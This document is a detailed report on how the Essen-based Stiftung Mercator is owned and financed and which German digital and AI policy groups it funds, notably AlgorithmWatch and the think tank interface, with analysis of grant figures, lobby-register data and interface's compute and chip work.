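# Stiftung Mercator and its funding of German digital and AI policy work

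## Who owns the foundation, where its money comes from and how it makes grants

Stiftung Mercator is a private charitable foundation in Essen, Germany. The Schmidt family of Duisburg set it up in 1996 and named it after the sixteenth-century cartographer Gerhard Mercator, who lived in Duisburg for decades. The family's fortune is linked to the retail group Metro, which the brothers Wilhelm Schmidt-Ruthenbeck and Ernst Schmidt co-founded in the 1960s. The foundation employs about 86 people, has offices in Berlin, Istanbul and Beijing, and runs programmes on climate, Europe's place in the world, social participation and digital society. In 2025, it approved around €61.3 million for 80 new projects, according to its annual report. Its digital programme funds think tanks, watchdog groups and research on the rules for AI, online platforms and digital markets.

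### The owner and the boards

Stiftung Mercator is a limited company (GmbH) with charitable status under tax law, not a foundation in the strict legal sense. This affects who controls it, because a GmbH has shareholders, while an ordinary German foundation has no owner. The founder of an ordinary foundation hands over assets and sets a purpose, and a state authority checks that the board keeps to it. Stiftung Mercator's only shareholder is the Meridian Stiftung, a charity also based in Essen.

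German company law by default lets the owner of a GmbH appoint and dismiss its managers, give them binding instructions and rewrite its articles. The articles can give the power of appointment to another body, such as an advisory board. Charitable status ties the assets to charitable purposes, so the owner cannot simply take them out for private use. Within that limit, Meridian can change the foundation's course far more easily than anyone could change the course of an ownerless foundation.

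Meridian, Stiftung Mercator's sole shareholder, was clearly involved in the foundation's latest change of leadership. In June 2025 Stiftung Mercator (2025) announced that Lars Grotewold would succeed Wolfgang Rohe, who was retiring, as chairman of the executive board on 1 January 2026. Ralf Ruhrmann, the chairman of Meridian, welcomed Grotewold on the shareholder's behalf. Frédéric Pflanz, who chairs Meridian's advisory board, said that "as shareholders" they had pressed for a very careful selection. Johannes Meier, who heads Stiftung Mercator's own advisory board, thanked Rohe and credited him with building up the digital programme since 2021. These statements don't establish which body formally made the appointment.

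Grotewold, a molecular biologist by training, had built up the foundation's climate work since 2009. He now runs the foundation with Markus Piduhn, who manages its finances. Two managers, or one manager and an authorised officer, must act together to bind the foundation, according to its 2022 accounts, *Jahresabschluss, Lagebericht und Bestätigungsvermerk*. The managers and the foundation's own advisory board seem to initiate changes of strategy that don't alter its purpose. The board encouraged the managers to revise the strategy in 2022, according to that year's annual report, and in 2025 they revised it again for the next five years.

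### Two donors behind the foundation

The foundation lives off yearly gifts from two other charities, not an endowment of its own. The clearest record of these gifts is the lobby register, the German parliament's public list of organisations that seek to influence federal politics. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) puts the 2025 total at about €58.6 million, of which about €48.6 million came from the Cambiata Stiftung in Zurich and about €10 million from Meridian.

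So the owner gives much less than Cambiata, and in other years the gap was even wider. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) lists gifts of €67.0 million for 2024, practically all from Cambiata. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht* (2024) lists €62.4 million for 2023, including €57.4 million from Cambiata. The entry names only donors who gave more than a tenth of the total, so it doesn't identify the source of the remaining €5 million. That money very probably came from Meridian, which still owed the foundation a pledge of exactly that size at the end of 2022. Over the three years, Cambiata supplied about 92 percent of the money.

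The Schmidt family also created Cambiata. They first endowed Stiftung Mercator and its Swiss sister, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, then gave further assets to Meridian and Cambiata. According to Stiftung Mercator's website, Meridian and Cambiata support the two Mercator foundations through regular donations. Using Swiss commercial register data, onlineinfo.ch's *Cambiata Stiftung* (2026) lists a broad charitable purpose for Cambiata, from education to climate protection, with the two Mercator foundations as particular recipients. Christine Schmid presides over Cambiata's board, and Stefan Tieben is her deputy.

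Cambiata and Meridian first pledge a sum, which the foundation books as income at once. The foundation can then call in the cash at four weeks' notice, when it can show that it needs it. The audited accounts therefore differ from the lobby register, which counts the cash received. The 2025 accounts, which carry an auditor's report (*Bestätigungsvermerk*) from Dr. Wassermann Audit, show donation income of €59.0 million, compared with €58.6 million in the register. The €0.4 million difference is the rise in outstanding pledges over the year, from €102.75 million to €103.15 million. The gap was much larger in 2024, when the foundation received €67.0 million but the donors newly pledged only about €50 million. Comparing the register's 2024 figure with the accounts' 2025 figure would suggest that donations fell by €8 million, although they rose by 18 percent in the accounts.

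The foundation had assets of €237.4 million at the end of 2025. More than four fifths of this consisted of pledges from the same two donors and a loan of €96 million to Cambiata, which is both the foundation's biggest donor and its biggest debtor. The loan is the largest item apart from the pledges. Until 2022 the foundation held this sum in securities and drew a dividend from the Lake Zurich Fund; Stiftung Mercator's *Jahresabschluss 2023* records the switch to a loan. The income from the loan works out at 6 percent in 2024 and 3 percent in 2025, when Cambiata paid only the guaranteed rate and no performance-related extra.

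All of these bodies are charities that the same family endowed, so there is nothing sinister in the arrangement. The managers say in the accounts that financial markets have only a minor direct effect on the foundation's results, but a bad decade on the markets would still affect it indirectly, by hitting Cambiata and Meridian first.

Outsiders cannot tell how large a financial shock the two donors, Cambiata and Meridian, could absorb. The donors' names, the yearly sums and the foundation's own balance sheet are public, but the 2025 accounts don't state the donors' assets, what they have invested in or whether they still hold Metro shares. In its 2020 annual report, Stiftung Mercator argued that for planning purposes it is in the same position as a foundation that lives off its own investments, because the family's charitable assets guarantee its funding. This seems fair as a description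 of cash flow, since the managers report that the money kept coming through the pandemic and that the donors have already promised the planned budget for the coming years. Still, the donors decide whether to make each new pledge, and Meridian made no new pledge in 2023.

### Approved sums and payouts

The foundation's headline figure each year is the approved sum, which is the total it commits to new projects when it approves them, often spread over several years. The payout is the money it spends in a given year, regardless of when it approved the projects. The table's figures come from the annual reports, starting with Stiftung Mercator's *Jahresbericht 2019* (2020), except those for 2021, which come from a press release, and those for 2023, which come from the foundation's website.

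| Year | Approved (€ million) | New projects | Paid out (€ million) | Approved since 1996 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 63.4 | 146 | 67.2 | 733 |
| 2020 | 64.2 | 123 | 57.0 | 798 |
| 2021 | 51.2 | 78 | 64.1 | about 849 (by addition) |
| 2022 | 58 | 91 | – | 907 |
| 2023 | 55 | 79 | – | 961 |
| 2024 | 58.5 | 108 | – | about 1,020 |
| 2025 | 61.3 | 80 | – | about 1,080 (by addition) |

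In 2020 the foundation approved €64.2 million and paid out €57.0 million, including €3.0 million for its own project staff. In 2021 approvals fell by a fifth, while the money the foundation "made available", in the words of its press release (Stiftung Mercator, 2022), rose by nearly 19 percent to €64.1 million. The €64.1 million is almost certainly a payout figure, because the percentage is correct only when compared with the 2020 payout minus staff costs. Looking only at approvals would therefore give the false impression that grantees received less in 2021.

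In 2025 the foundation approved €1.65 million for AlgorithmWatch, a watchdog group that examines the use of algorithms and AI. The funding runs from July 2026 to June 2030, but the full amount counts towards the approved sum for 2025.

The foundation does not always distinguish between money approved and money paid out. Its press release gives the total from 1996 to the end of 2021 as "over 860 million euros". Approvals for that period add up to about €849 million, and the total passes €860 million only if the 2021 payout is added to the approvals from earlier years. Stiftung Mercator's *Standing up for democracy*, a press release on the year 2023, describes the sum approved that year as "spent".

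Stiftung Mercator has published two figures for the funding it approved in 2024. Its annual report gives €58.5 million, including follow-up commitments to existing projects, while its 2025 accounts give €53.4 million. The lower figure may be a mistake, because it is identical to that year's grant expense, a separate accounting item, and the higher figure fits the running total better.

A third measure is grant expense, the amount the foundation books for grants, which can differ from what it pays out in a given year. Grant expense was €56.9 million in 2025. The amount the foundation still owed on approved projects fell that year from €118.4 million to €111.5 million, so it must have paid out more than it booked, probably a little over €60 million.

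### How a grant comes about

Organisations apply to the foundation with a project, and far more apply than it can fund. It chooses by how well a proposal fits its themes and strategy. The guidelines that Stiftung Mercator publishes for applicants are more precise about what it will not pay for:

- individuals, and groups such as families or schools
- commercial projects and institutions
- commitments without an end date
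- gaps in public budgets
- construction
- international projects with no visible relevance to Germany
- apps, films and other products that do not form part of one of its projects

An organisation based abroad must also pass a check of its non-profit status.

The foundation funds others to carry out about 80 percent of its projects and runs the rest itself. These are shares of the number of projects, not of the money. The average grant for a new project rose from about €434,000 in 2019 to about €766,000 in 2025.

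The foundation gives money in several forms, some easier for outsiders to trace than others. Project funding pays for a named piece of work, so outsiders can compare the grant with what it produced and judge whether it was worth the money. In 2025, for example, the foundation approved €1 million for Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation, to study online information around European elections from 2026 to 2028.

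An organisation can spend core funding as it sees fit within its purposes. The AlgorithmWatch grant is core funding, with the stated aim of helping the group reorganise around a new strategy and build a more resilient structure. Grantees tend to value such money because it covers rent, management and work on questions that no funder has yet thought of. Because the grant isn't tied to particular projects, nobody can say which of the group's studies or campaigns it paid for. The foundation rules out open-ended commitments, so core funding also has a fixed term, which is four years for AlgorithmWatch.

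Partner organisations are bodies that the foundation has set up, alone or with others, and in which it holds shares. One is Agora Digitale Transformation, a Berlin think tank that it founded in 2022 and wholly owns. The foundation describes its partner organisations as working "independently and flexibly", but as the sole shareholder of this think tank, a GmbH, it has the same default powers over its managers and articles of association as Meridian has over the foundation's.

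In a pooled fund, several foundations combine their money and a joint management chooses the recipients. In 2020 Stiftung Mercator approved €910,000 for the second phase of Civitates, a fund led by the Network of European Foundations that supports civil society groups in embattled democracies. Money given this way takes the most steps to trace, because the foundation's project list shows the fund as the recipient and the final recipients have to be looked up in the fund's own grants.

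Much of the foundation's digital funding goes to work on three EU laws. The AI Act, in force since August 2024 and applicable in stages, bans some uses of AI, regulates others according to their risk, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to act on illegal content and explain how they moderate. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, for instance to elections. The Digital Markets Act bars the few companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers, such as Google and Apple, from using their position to shut out competitors. The foundation also lobbies in its own name for a stricter version of this law, as its Lobbyregister entry shows.

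## What the digital programme pays for, and how it compares with other European funders

Stiftung Mercator came to digital policy late. Until 2020 its main themes were Europe, integration, climate change and cultural education. That year it ended its work on cultural education, judging that the subject was now firmly established in the schools of every federal state, and made digital society one of the four themes of a new strategy, *Mercator 2025*. The programme began with the ethics of algorithms. It now concentrates on how the state applies its digital laws and how much power a few technology companies should have.

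### Three versions of the aims

In its 2020 annual report, Stiftung Mercator set the programme three tasks: to help adapt the norms for living together, to defend democracy against the harmful effects of digitalisation, and to make people more able and willing to take part in public debate. The managers argued that algorithms increasingly determine what people see online, what prices they are offered and what opportunities they have. They didn't mention market power in this passage.

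Stiftung Mercator's later programme page, *Digital Society*, is more practical. It focuses on a democratic digital public sphere and the digital transformation of the state. It also covers digital business models and markets, and calls for digital policies to be "effectively enforced". The interest in enforcement makes sense for a time when the EU had passed its large digital laws and had to apply them.

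Stiftung Mercator went further when it revised its strategy in 2025. According to that year's annual report, it wants to promote competition policy that curbs the market power of a few corporations and reduces structural dependencies. The revision mostly confirmed a shift already under way, since in 2024 the foundation had approved money for two groups that work on the power of big technology companies. The foundation also lobbies for the same aim, calling in its Lobbyregister entry for the Digital Markets Act to cover cloud computing and generative AI.

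### The main grants

The table is a partial list of the larger digital and AI grants, plus a few small ones that illustrate the change of direction. The sums are the amounts approved, and the first column gives the year of approval or announcement. The table leaves out two think tanks, interface and the foundation's own Agora Digitale Transformation. Agora got €8.6 million in 2022, more than twice as much as any recipient below.

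| Year | Recipient | Purpose | Term | Approved (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf | Monitor of public opinion on AI | 2021–2024 | 1,140,000 |
| 2020 | HIIG, Berlin | Ethics of digitalisation | 2020–2022 | 970,000 |
| 2020 | European AI Fund | Civil society's part in AI policy | 2020–2023 | 775,000 |
| 2020 | Center for Advanced Internet Studies | Digital ethics | 2021–2024 | 300,000 |
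| 2022 | Universities of Bonn and Cambridge | Just and sustainable AI | from 2022 | 3,800,000 |
| 2023 | Germanwatch | Bits & Bäume, a movement on climate and digital policy | July 2023–April 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| 2023 | Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte | Users' rights against platforms | Aug. 2023–July 2026 | 475,000 |
| 2024 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | Online risks to elections | Aug. 2024–Jan. 2026 | 257,000 |
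| 2024 | Network of European Foundations | Transatlantic exchange on AI policy | Sept. 2024–Nov. 2025 | 250,000 |
| 2024 | Finanzwende Recherche | Big technology companies in finance | May 2024–Aug. 2025 | 173,300 |
| 2024 | Rebalance Now | Start-up phase of a group against monopoly power | Jan. 2025–March 2026 | 100,000 |
| 2025 | AlgorithmWatch | Core funding | July 2026–June 2030 | 1,650,000 |
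| 2025 | HIIG, Berlin | Core funding | from 2025 | 4,000,000, jointly with two other foundations |
| 2025 | Democracy Reporting International | Online information around elections | 2026–2028 | 1,000,000 |
| 2025 | BME, an association of purchasing managers | Reform of public IT procurement | Feb. 2026–Jan. 2028 | 598,500 |
| 2025 | Finanzwende Recherche | Supervision of big technology companies in finance | 2026–2027 | 330,000 |
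| 2025 | Gesellschaft für Informatik | Forum for young people on digital policy | Aug.–Oct. 2025 | 100,000 |

The programme's total annual cost is hard to determine because the audited 2025 accounts don't divide grants by programme. The total for 2020 can be calculated from that year's complete project list. The foundation had no digital heading yet and filed its AI grants under science. Those grants and a small one for SNV, as interface was then called, add up to about €3.3 million, or 5 percent of all funding approved that year. In 2022, Agora Digitale Transformation alone received 15 percent of approved funding. The digital grants in the table for 2025 come to €3.7 million, or 6 percent, which is a minimum because it excludes Mercator's share of the HIIG grant.

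In 2020 almost three quarters of the digital programme's funding went to universities and research institutes. The Düsseldorf monitoring project tracked what Germans think about AI, and its results went to decision-makers. HIIG, the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, brought researchers and practitioners together to work out how to apply ethical principles in practice. The universities of Bonn and Cambridge received the largest research grant, €3.8 million starting in 2022, to study how AI can serve social justice and sustainability.

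The programme continued to fund research afterwards. In October 2025 HIIG (2025) announced €4 million from the Joachim Herz Stiftung, Stiftung Mercator and the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Demokratie. It was the first time three foundations had jointly given the institute core funding. HIIG is using the money to reorganise its research around democratic change, the future of law, and entrepreneurship, alongside its existing work on AI and society.

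Most of the newer project grants go to organisations that want to affect how the authorities apply a law, most often the Digital Services Act. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a legal charity, helps users invoke their new rights against platforms in a project that Stiftung Mercator approved in 2023. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue develops methods for studying false information in audiovisual content around two German elections, and tests the access to platform data to which the law entitles researchers. Democracy Reporting International's findings are meant to help with applying both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. These three grants total about €1.7 million.

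The work on market power has received only about €600,000 so far, in three grants. Finanzwende Recherche, a charity that examines the financial sector, used its first grant for studies, training and background talks on why large technology companies are moving into finance. Its second grant is for developing proposals for better supervision, including controls under competition law. That grant is almost twice as large as the first but runs for 24 months instead of 16, so the monthly amount rises by only about a quarter. Rebalance Now used its €100,000 to build up expertise and contacts. If the foundation is serious about market power in its 2025 strategy, funding for this work should grow.

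In 2020 the foundation's integration programme, which is separate from its digital programme, approved €880,000 for the University of Hildesheim to develop and test an algorithm-assisted method of distributing asylum seekers. Some of the digital programme's grantees exist to scrutinise this kind of system.

### AlgorithmWatch

AlgorithmWatch, a charitable company in Berlin since 2017, studies automated systems that make decisions about people or help prepare those decisions. Schöpflin Stiftung, which also funds the group, gives credit checks, the selection of job applicants and visas as examples on its page *AlgorithmWatch*. The group combines journalism, technical tests and lobbying. Its managing director, Matthias Spielkamp, owns half of the company.

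Mercator's first grant to AlgorithmWatch funded three years of policy and advocacy work. AlgorithmWatch's announcement, *From evidence to impact*, gives neither a date nor an amount. The grant isn't among the foundation's approvals for 2020, so it very probably came later. AlgorithmWatch's Lobbyregister entries show that it received between €310,001 and €320,000 from Mercator in 2024 and between €230,001 and €240,000 in 2025. If the remaining year was similar, these payments suggest the grant was worth roughly €0.8 million.

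In the announcement, AlgorithmWatch argued that Germany's digital rights groups had too little money to have the influence they should. It said that each of the big environmental organisations, such as Greenpeace or BUND, probably had more money than all the political initiatives for digital rights combined. Stiftung Mercator's digital programme commissioned a field study, *Die Digitalpolitische Zivilgesellschaft* (2024), on the state and future of the German groups that work on digital policy, with a focus on lawmaking and advocacy. Its subtitle describes the field as growing up, and its last chapter is about a new paradigm for funders.

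AlgorithmWatch's best-known recent success concerns chatbots and elections. Around the 2024 state elections in Saxony, Thuringia and Brandenburg, it gave 817 prompts on 14 topics to language models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and collected 598,717 answers. Many errors it had found a year earlier were still there. Until 28 August 2024, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot answered nearly all the group's questions about candidates. After Microsoft changed it that day, it blocked more than 80 percent of them.

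AlgorithmWatch's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) gives two accounts of how this happened. In the editorial, Spielkamp writes that the group forced Microsoft to act. The research chapter attributes it to better data sharing with the company. Both can be true, but the causal claim relies on AlgorithmWatch's own word. The European Commission's election guidelines, which advise large platforms on handling risks, are better evidence of the group's influence because anyone can check that they cite its research as an example of the dangers of AI.

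AlgorithmWatch has been very active on the AI Act, but the results are harder to identify. In May 2024 it told the Bundestag's digital committee that Germany should completely ban remote biometric identification (recognising people from a distance, for instance by their faces) in public spaces. It sent members of parliament two papers on the AI Act that spring. In October 2025 it sent the digital ministry an 11-page opinion on the draft law that applies the act in Germany, asking for a supervisory authority that ordinary people can easily reach.

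In July 2026 AlgorithmWatch's entry in the lobby register still listed the accessible authority and the ban among its aims. It also listed a public register of the AI systems that German authorities use, an idea Mercator has discussed with a member of parliament. The first grant was for policy and advocacy, so this work is closer to what Mercator paid for than the chatbot study is. Measured by changes to the law, the results have been modest, though the group declares that it spends only €30,001 to €40,000 a year on lobbying.

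The new core grant, whose title translates as "From impact to the public", averages €412,500 a year, about three quarters more than Mercator paid in 2025 and equal to a fifth of the group's income that year. AlgorithmWatch's *Transparency & Governance reporting* names four funders that each supplied more than a tenth of its 2025 budget:

- the federal ministry for education and family affairs (€420,001 to €430,000)
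- the Alfred Landecker Foundation (€270,001 to €280,000)
- the Schöpflin Stiftung (€270,001 to €280,000)
- Stiftung Mercator (€230,001 to €240,000)

Unless the others give more, Mercator will become the largest private funder.

According to AlgorithmWatch's *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026), its income fell from €2.05 million to €2.01 million in 2025, while its average staff grew from 21.5 to 27 and staff costs rose by 30 percent. It made a loss of €10,000, after a surplus of €341,000 in 2024, and the grant money it had received but not yet spent fell by almost half, to €384,000. Four years of predictable funding from Mercator will help, but it will also make Mercator harder to replace in 2030.

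### Pooled funds

In 2020 the foundation also helped fund AI policy work in the rest of Europe through the European AI Fund, now the European AI & Society Fund. The Network of European Foundations, a Brussels association that runs joint projects for its members, hosts this pooled fund, which helps civil society organisations take part in debates on how Europe regulates and uses AI. Mercator approved €775,000 for 2020 to 2023. The grant was well timed because the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on it in December 2023.

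Mercator's next known grant for AI policy to the same host was the €250,000 for transatlantic exchange, which ran from September 2024 to November 2025. The project was based on the idea that European groups would have more success in AI policy if they exchanged views with American civil society experts. Mercator's project description covers competition control alongside AI regulation and industrial policy, which is another sign that the interest in market power came before the new strategy.

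The €910,000 for Civitates is only partly digital funding. The foundation listed it under Europe, but the fund also supports a diverse public debate, and some of its money has gone to digital groups.

AlgorithmWatch is one of them. The Schöpflin Stiftung's page lists Civitates, the European AI Fund and Mercator itself among the group's funders, so some of Mercator's money may also have reached AlgorithmWatch indirectly, through the two funds. The lobby register shows only the direct payments. Any indirect sums are probably small, since Mercator is one of several contributors and each fund has many recipients, but they would make Mercator's total support larger than its direct grants.

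### How other funders compare

Mercator is smaller than some other German foundations in this field. The Robert Bosch Stiftung invested about €195 million across all its areas in 2025, more than three times what Mercator approved. The Bertelsmann Stiftung spent €76.2 million, according to its *Review of our work in 2025*, but only about €1.8 million of this went to its programme on digitalisation and the common good, slightly less than in 2024. Mercator's grant to one think tank, Agora Digitale Transformation, averages nearly as much, at €1.7 million a year, so Mercator almost certainly spends more than Bertelsmann on digital policy.

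Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Annual Report 2025* describes it as an operating foundation that develops and initiates all its projects itself, whereas Mercator mostly funds projects run by others. An outside watchdog group therefore has a much better chance of getting funding from Mercator. The distinction isn't absolute, since the Schöpflin Stiftung names Bertelsmann as one of AlgorithmWatch's funders.

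The Robert Bosch Stiftung has made AI a key topic across its existing work. Its paper *Between opportunities and risks* (2026) mentions a showroom for digital health and a programme with Stanford University that trains educators, who then teach other teachers about AI. The foundation supports policy work through the European AI & Society Fund. Mercator puts more weight on changing the rules, and it chooses many of the organisations it funds itself.

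Open Society Foundations, created by George Soros, and Luminate, set up by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, work more like Mercator. Both fund independent organisations, and Open Society, like Mercator, funds AlgorithmWatch. Both work in many countries, and Open Society's worldwide budget is many times larger than Mercator's, so total budgets are a poor measure of who has more influence in Berlin. Mercator has the advantage of being local, with an office in the city. It lobbies the Bundestag directly and can support a German group for most of a decade.

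Coefficient Giving, an American funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has different priorities. It is one of the main funders of work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as AI helping people build biological weapons or humans losing control of it. It also funds alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. interface's *Financial Transparency* lists both Coefficient Giving and Mercator as funders of its work on the chip industry, its data science unit and its core budget.

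### Catastrophic risk and alignment

No known Mercator grant funds work on catastrophic risk or alignment. There are none in the complete project list for 2020 or in the table. The foundation has approved more than 400 projects since 2020, so a small grant for such work is possible, but it would fit poorly with the programme's aims.

In their foreword to the 2022 annual report, written soon after the release of ChatGPT, Stiftung Mercator's managers noted that some scientists had compared the risks of AI to a pandemic or a nuclear war. They argued for using the technology with a sense of proportion and letting values guide the digital transformation, and they presented Agora Digitale Transformation as one contribution to this. A 2025 grant mentions risks from AI models, but it is worth €10,000 and concerns synthetic data in social research. Mercator could still support work on these risks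 indirectly, because interface can choose to spend its core funding from Mercator on the safety of general-purpose models.

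## The think tank interface: what Mercator gave and what the work produced

The think tank interface advises politicians on technology policy, and it relies on Mercator more than its website suggests. In 2025 it received almost €900,000 from the foundation, more than half of the gifts it declared in the lobby register. Its work ranges from cybersecurity to the electricity that AI data centres use, and other funders pay for much of this work.

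### From Stiftung Neue Verantwortung to interface

interface started in 2008 as Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), or "New Responsibility Foundation", though it is legally a registered association. The financial crisis had convinced its founders that government, business, universities and civil society had to work together on large problems. interface doesn't name its first backers in its account of these years. Its members have included the headhunting firm Egon Zehnder, the consultancy Deekeling Arndt and the German Olympic sports confederation. These are unusual for a technology think tank, so they may well date from the early period.

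In 2015 SNV turned to technology and its effects on society, where it saw a gap among German think tanks. Part of its argument for filling the gap is that technologists can earn ten times as much in private companies as in the public sector, so the state lacks expertise, and companies and industry groups often supply it instead. A think tank funded mainly by charitable and public money can offer technical advice without a product to protect.

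SNV also tried to interest other foundations in the subject. *Digitalisierung braucht Zivilgesellschaft*, which it published with PHINEO, Bertelsmann Stiftung and Robert Bosch Stiftung, argued that business dominated the political debate on digitalisation and ended with advice to funders on how to strengthen charities in this field. Bertelsmann and Bosch are themselves large foundations, and Bosch has also given SNV core funding.

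SNV renamed itself interface in 2024. By then it had shifted much of its attention to European laws, and it wanted a name that suited an international audience. Its European expansion consists of this shift and a plan to recruit staff across the continent, while the headquarters stay in Berlin. In May 2026, for example, interface published a tracker of national laws that restrict minors' access to social media, and a data brief on AI start-ups in five markets. The expansion hasn't yet made the organisation bigger. According to its annual accounts (*Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*), staff costs fell from €1.80 million in 2024 to €1.73 million in 2025.

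### The known grants and payments

| Year | Purpose | Sum (€) | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI analysis unit, 2020–2021 | 98,860 | approved |
| 2024 | Data science unit, technology and geopolitics, oversight of platforms, AI, core funding | 580,001–590,000 | received, according to the lobby register |
| 2024 | Chips, platform regulation, data science unit | 305,000 | "received", according to interface's website |
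| 2025 | The same purposes as in the register for 2024 | 890,001–900,000 | received, according to the lobby register |

The two figures for 2024 are rival accounts of the same year, so they should not be added together.

The 2020 grant made up about 3 percent of Stiftung Mercator's digital grants that year. The foundation described the grant's purpose only as an AI analysis unit for social questions. Mercator also funds interface's current data science unit, which gathers data or investigates algorithms when a policy problem lacks basic research. This unit may have grown out of the 2020 grant.

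It is unclear what Mercator gave between 2021 and 2023. SNV's Lobbyregister entry for 2022 lists four private donors that gave more than €20,000: the Datev, Evonik and Robert Bosch foundations and the company Siemens. Mercator isn't listed, but the entry probably left out project grants, because all four donors gave interface core funding in 2024, in almost the same amounts. So Mercator probably gave SNV no sizeable core funding in 2022, but it could have funded projects.

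Mercator's gifts to interface rise steeply in the later Lobbyregister entries. They made up about 43 percent of the €1.37 million that interface received in gifts according to the entry for 2024, and about 55 percent of €1.61 million according to the entry for 2025. Over the two years, interface received just under €1.5 million from the foundation. The entries don't show how much Mercator had approved in total, or for how many years.

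Public funding shrank over the same period. The federal culture commissioner's office, which had funded research on auditing platforms' recommendation systems, gave between €190,001 and €200,000 in 2024 and is not listed for 2025. Mercator's share of gifts and larger public grants combined rose from about a third in 2024 to nearly half in 2025.

### How large was Mercator's share in 2024?

On its website interface lists every funder for 2024, and Mercator comes only fourth, with €305,000. Ahead of it are the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, with €606,000 in two grants, Luminate with €350,000 and the culture commissioner with €346,000. The register puts Mercator first, with almost twice as much money. The share therefore depends on which figures are combined:

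| Mercator's sum | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| €305,000 (website) | €2.73 million, all sums in the website's funder list | 11% |
| €305,000 (website) | €2.33 million, income in the audited accounts | 13% |
| €305,000 (website) | €1.86 million, income on the website | 16% |
| about €585,000 (register) | €1.86 million, income on the website | 31–32% |

The difference is most likely due to timing. Foundations often pay for several years' work in advance, and a charity can record that money either when it arrives or when it is used. The register appears to count it on arrival, while the website's funder list seems to assign it to the year of use. interface doesn't confirm this, and its website describes the sums in the funder list as "funding received", which counts against this explanation. But three pieces of evidence support it.

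The large American grants don't fit into the register's total for 2024. The register names only two donors, Mercator and the Carl Zeiss Stiftung, and subtracting their gifts leaves about €600,000 for everyone else. The website lists €956,000 from Hewlett and Luminate alone, so they must have paid at least part of this in another year.

Second, the register shows more money than the website for Mercator and Carl Zeiss but less for the culture commissioner. Omissions from the website alone therefore can't explain the differences.

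Third, the accounts show that interface holds a lot of money it has yet to use. At the end of 2024 it had €366,000 in unspent donations and another €1.23 million in donations that it might have to pay back under certain conditions. For 2025, interface declared about €1.88 million in gifts and large public grants, but the item in its accounts that includes grants came to €2.27 million. Changes in the two donation balances explain about €310,000 of this €390,000 gap, and miscellaneous income could explain the rest.

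The 16 percent figure is misleading because it divides €305,000 of money used by the website's total for money received. That total uses the same basis as the register, since the foundation grants and company donations in it add up to €1,370,565, which falls within the register's range for gifts. The right figure for money received is 31 to 32 percent.

For money used, the share is 11 to 13 percent. The range is wide because the funder list adds up to about €400,000 more than the income in the accounts. The difference is close to the €366,000 in unspent donations, but this may be a coincidence. The website also appears to have at least one error. It gives total spending for 2024 as both €2.51 million and €2.31 million, and only the lower figure matches the accounts.

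If this explanation is right, interface carried over roughly €280,000 of Mercator's 2024 money into later years. In that case, Mercator was a mid-sized funder of interface's work in 2024 but will have paid for much more of the work since.

### Compute and the electricity grid

Some of interface's recent work is about compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Developers link thousands of specialised chips into clusters that work on one model. The compute used in training is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the running time. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful calculations per second would reach that threshold in about 29 days.

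Compute therefore matters for both safety rules and industrial policy. A country that wants its own large models needs chips, buildings and a lot of electricity. In May 2026 interface published *From Chips to Grids*, a study of how energy constraints affect the expansion of AI compute in Europe. On the same day, interface sent a 58-page paper, very probably this study, to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and four ministries.

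interface argues that large AI clusters differ so fundamentally from traditional data centres that the law should treat them as a separate category. It wants operators to meet minimum standards of energy efficiency and to reduce or shift their electricity use when the grid is under strain, which is known as demand response. Authorities would have to assess whether a cluster is compatible with the grid before approving it.

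Operators would also have to disclose how heavily they use their clusters, how much computing they get from each megawatt-hour, and how they allocate capacity. The law would later phase in binding minimum targets for use, probably because an underused cluster ties up chips and a grid connection that others could use.

The same concern applies to the AI gigafactories, the very large computing centres that the EU plans to support. The summary in the register doesn't mention them, but they would be obvious candidates for the new category. *Built For Purpose?*, a policy brief listed in Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Project News*, is devoted to gigafactories and looks at scenarios based on demand. Demand is a sensible place to start, because a gigafactory without enough customers would still be expensive and strain the grid.

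Mercator may have helped pay for *From Chips to Grids*, since its funding covers AI, technology and geopolitics, as well as core costs. The register links gifts to programmes, not to single papers, so it doesn't show whether Mercator money went to this one.

### Chips

The work on chips is older, and governments paid for a good part of it. In 2022 the Dutch economics ministry gave SNV between €90,001 and €100,000 to analyse the global semiconductor supply chain and Europe's position in it, assess which dependencies threatened competitiveness or national security, and recommend what to do. The same year, the German Foreign Office gave SNV between €130,001 and €140,000 for a similar project, with recommendations for the federal government, and for work on cyber diplomacy.

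A June 2021 paper on the semiconductor supply chain appears to be a joint publication by Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) and MERICS, a China institute and Mercator partner organisation. If so, Mercator may have indirectly supported SNV's chip work before it became a known funder of that work.

The later papers moved from mapping the supply chain to criticising European policy. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Global Chip Dynamics* lists an October 2023 analysis of technology partnerships by Jan-Peter Kleinhans and Julia Christina Hess, and a June 2024 study by Hess of the environmental impact of chip production. In July 2024 Kleinhans argued that Europe's chip ambitions lacked a strategy and that the member states had to drive the next steps. In September, in an article whose title translates as "Lots of carrot, little stick", Hess argued that chip makers should get subsidies only if they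 manufacture sustainably.

By 2024 the programme had a wide mix of funders. The Korea Foundation gave €46,000 for it, and the consultancies GOPA and Rhodium paid fees of €47,000 and €39,000. Mercator and Coefficient Giving supported it as part of larger sums. This evidence is not enough to credit Mercator with any one of these chip papers.

### AI search summaries and the limits of the evidence

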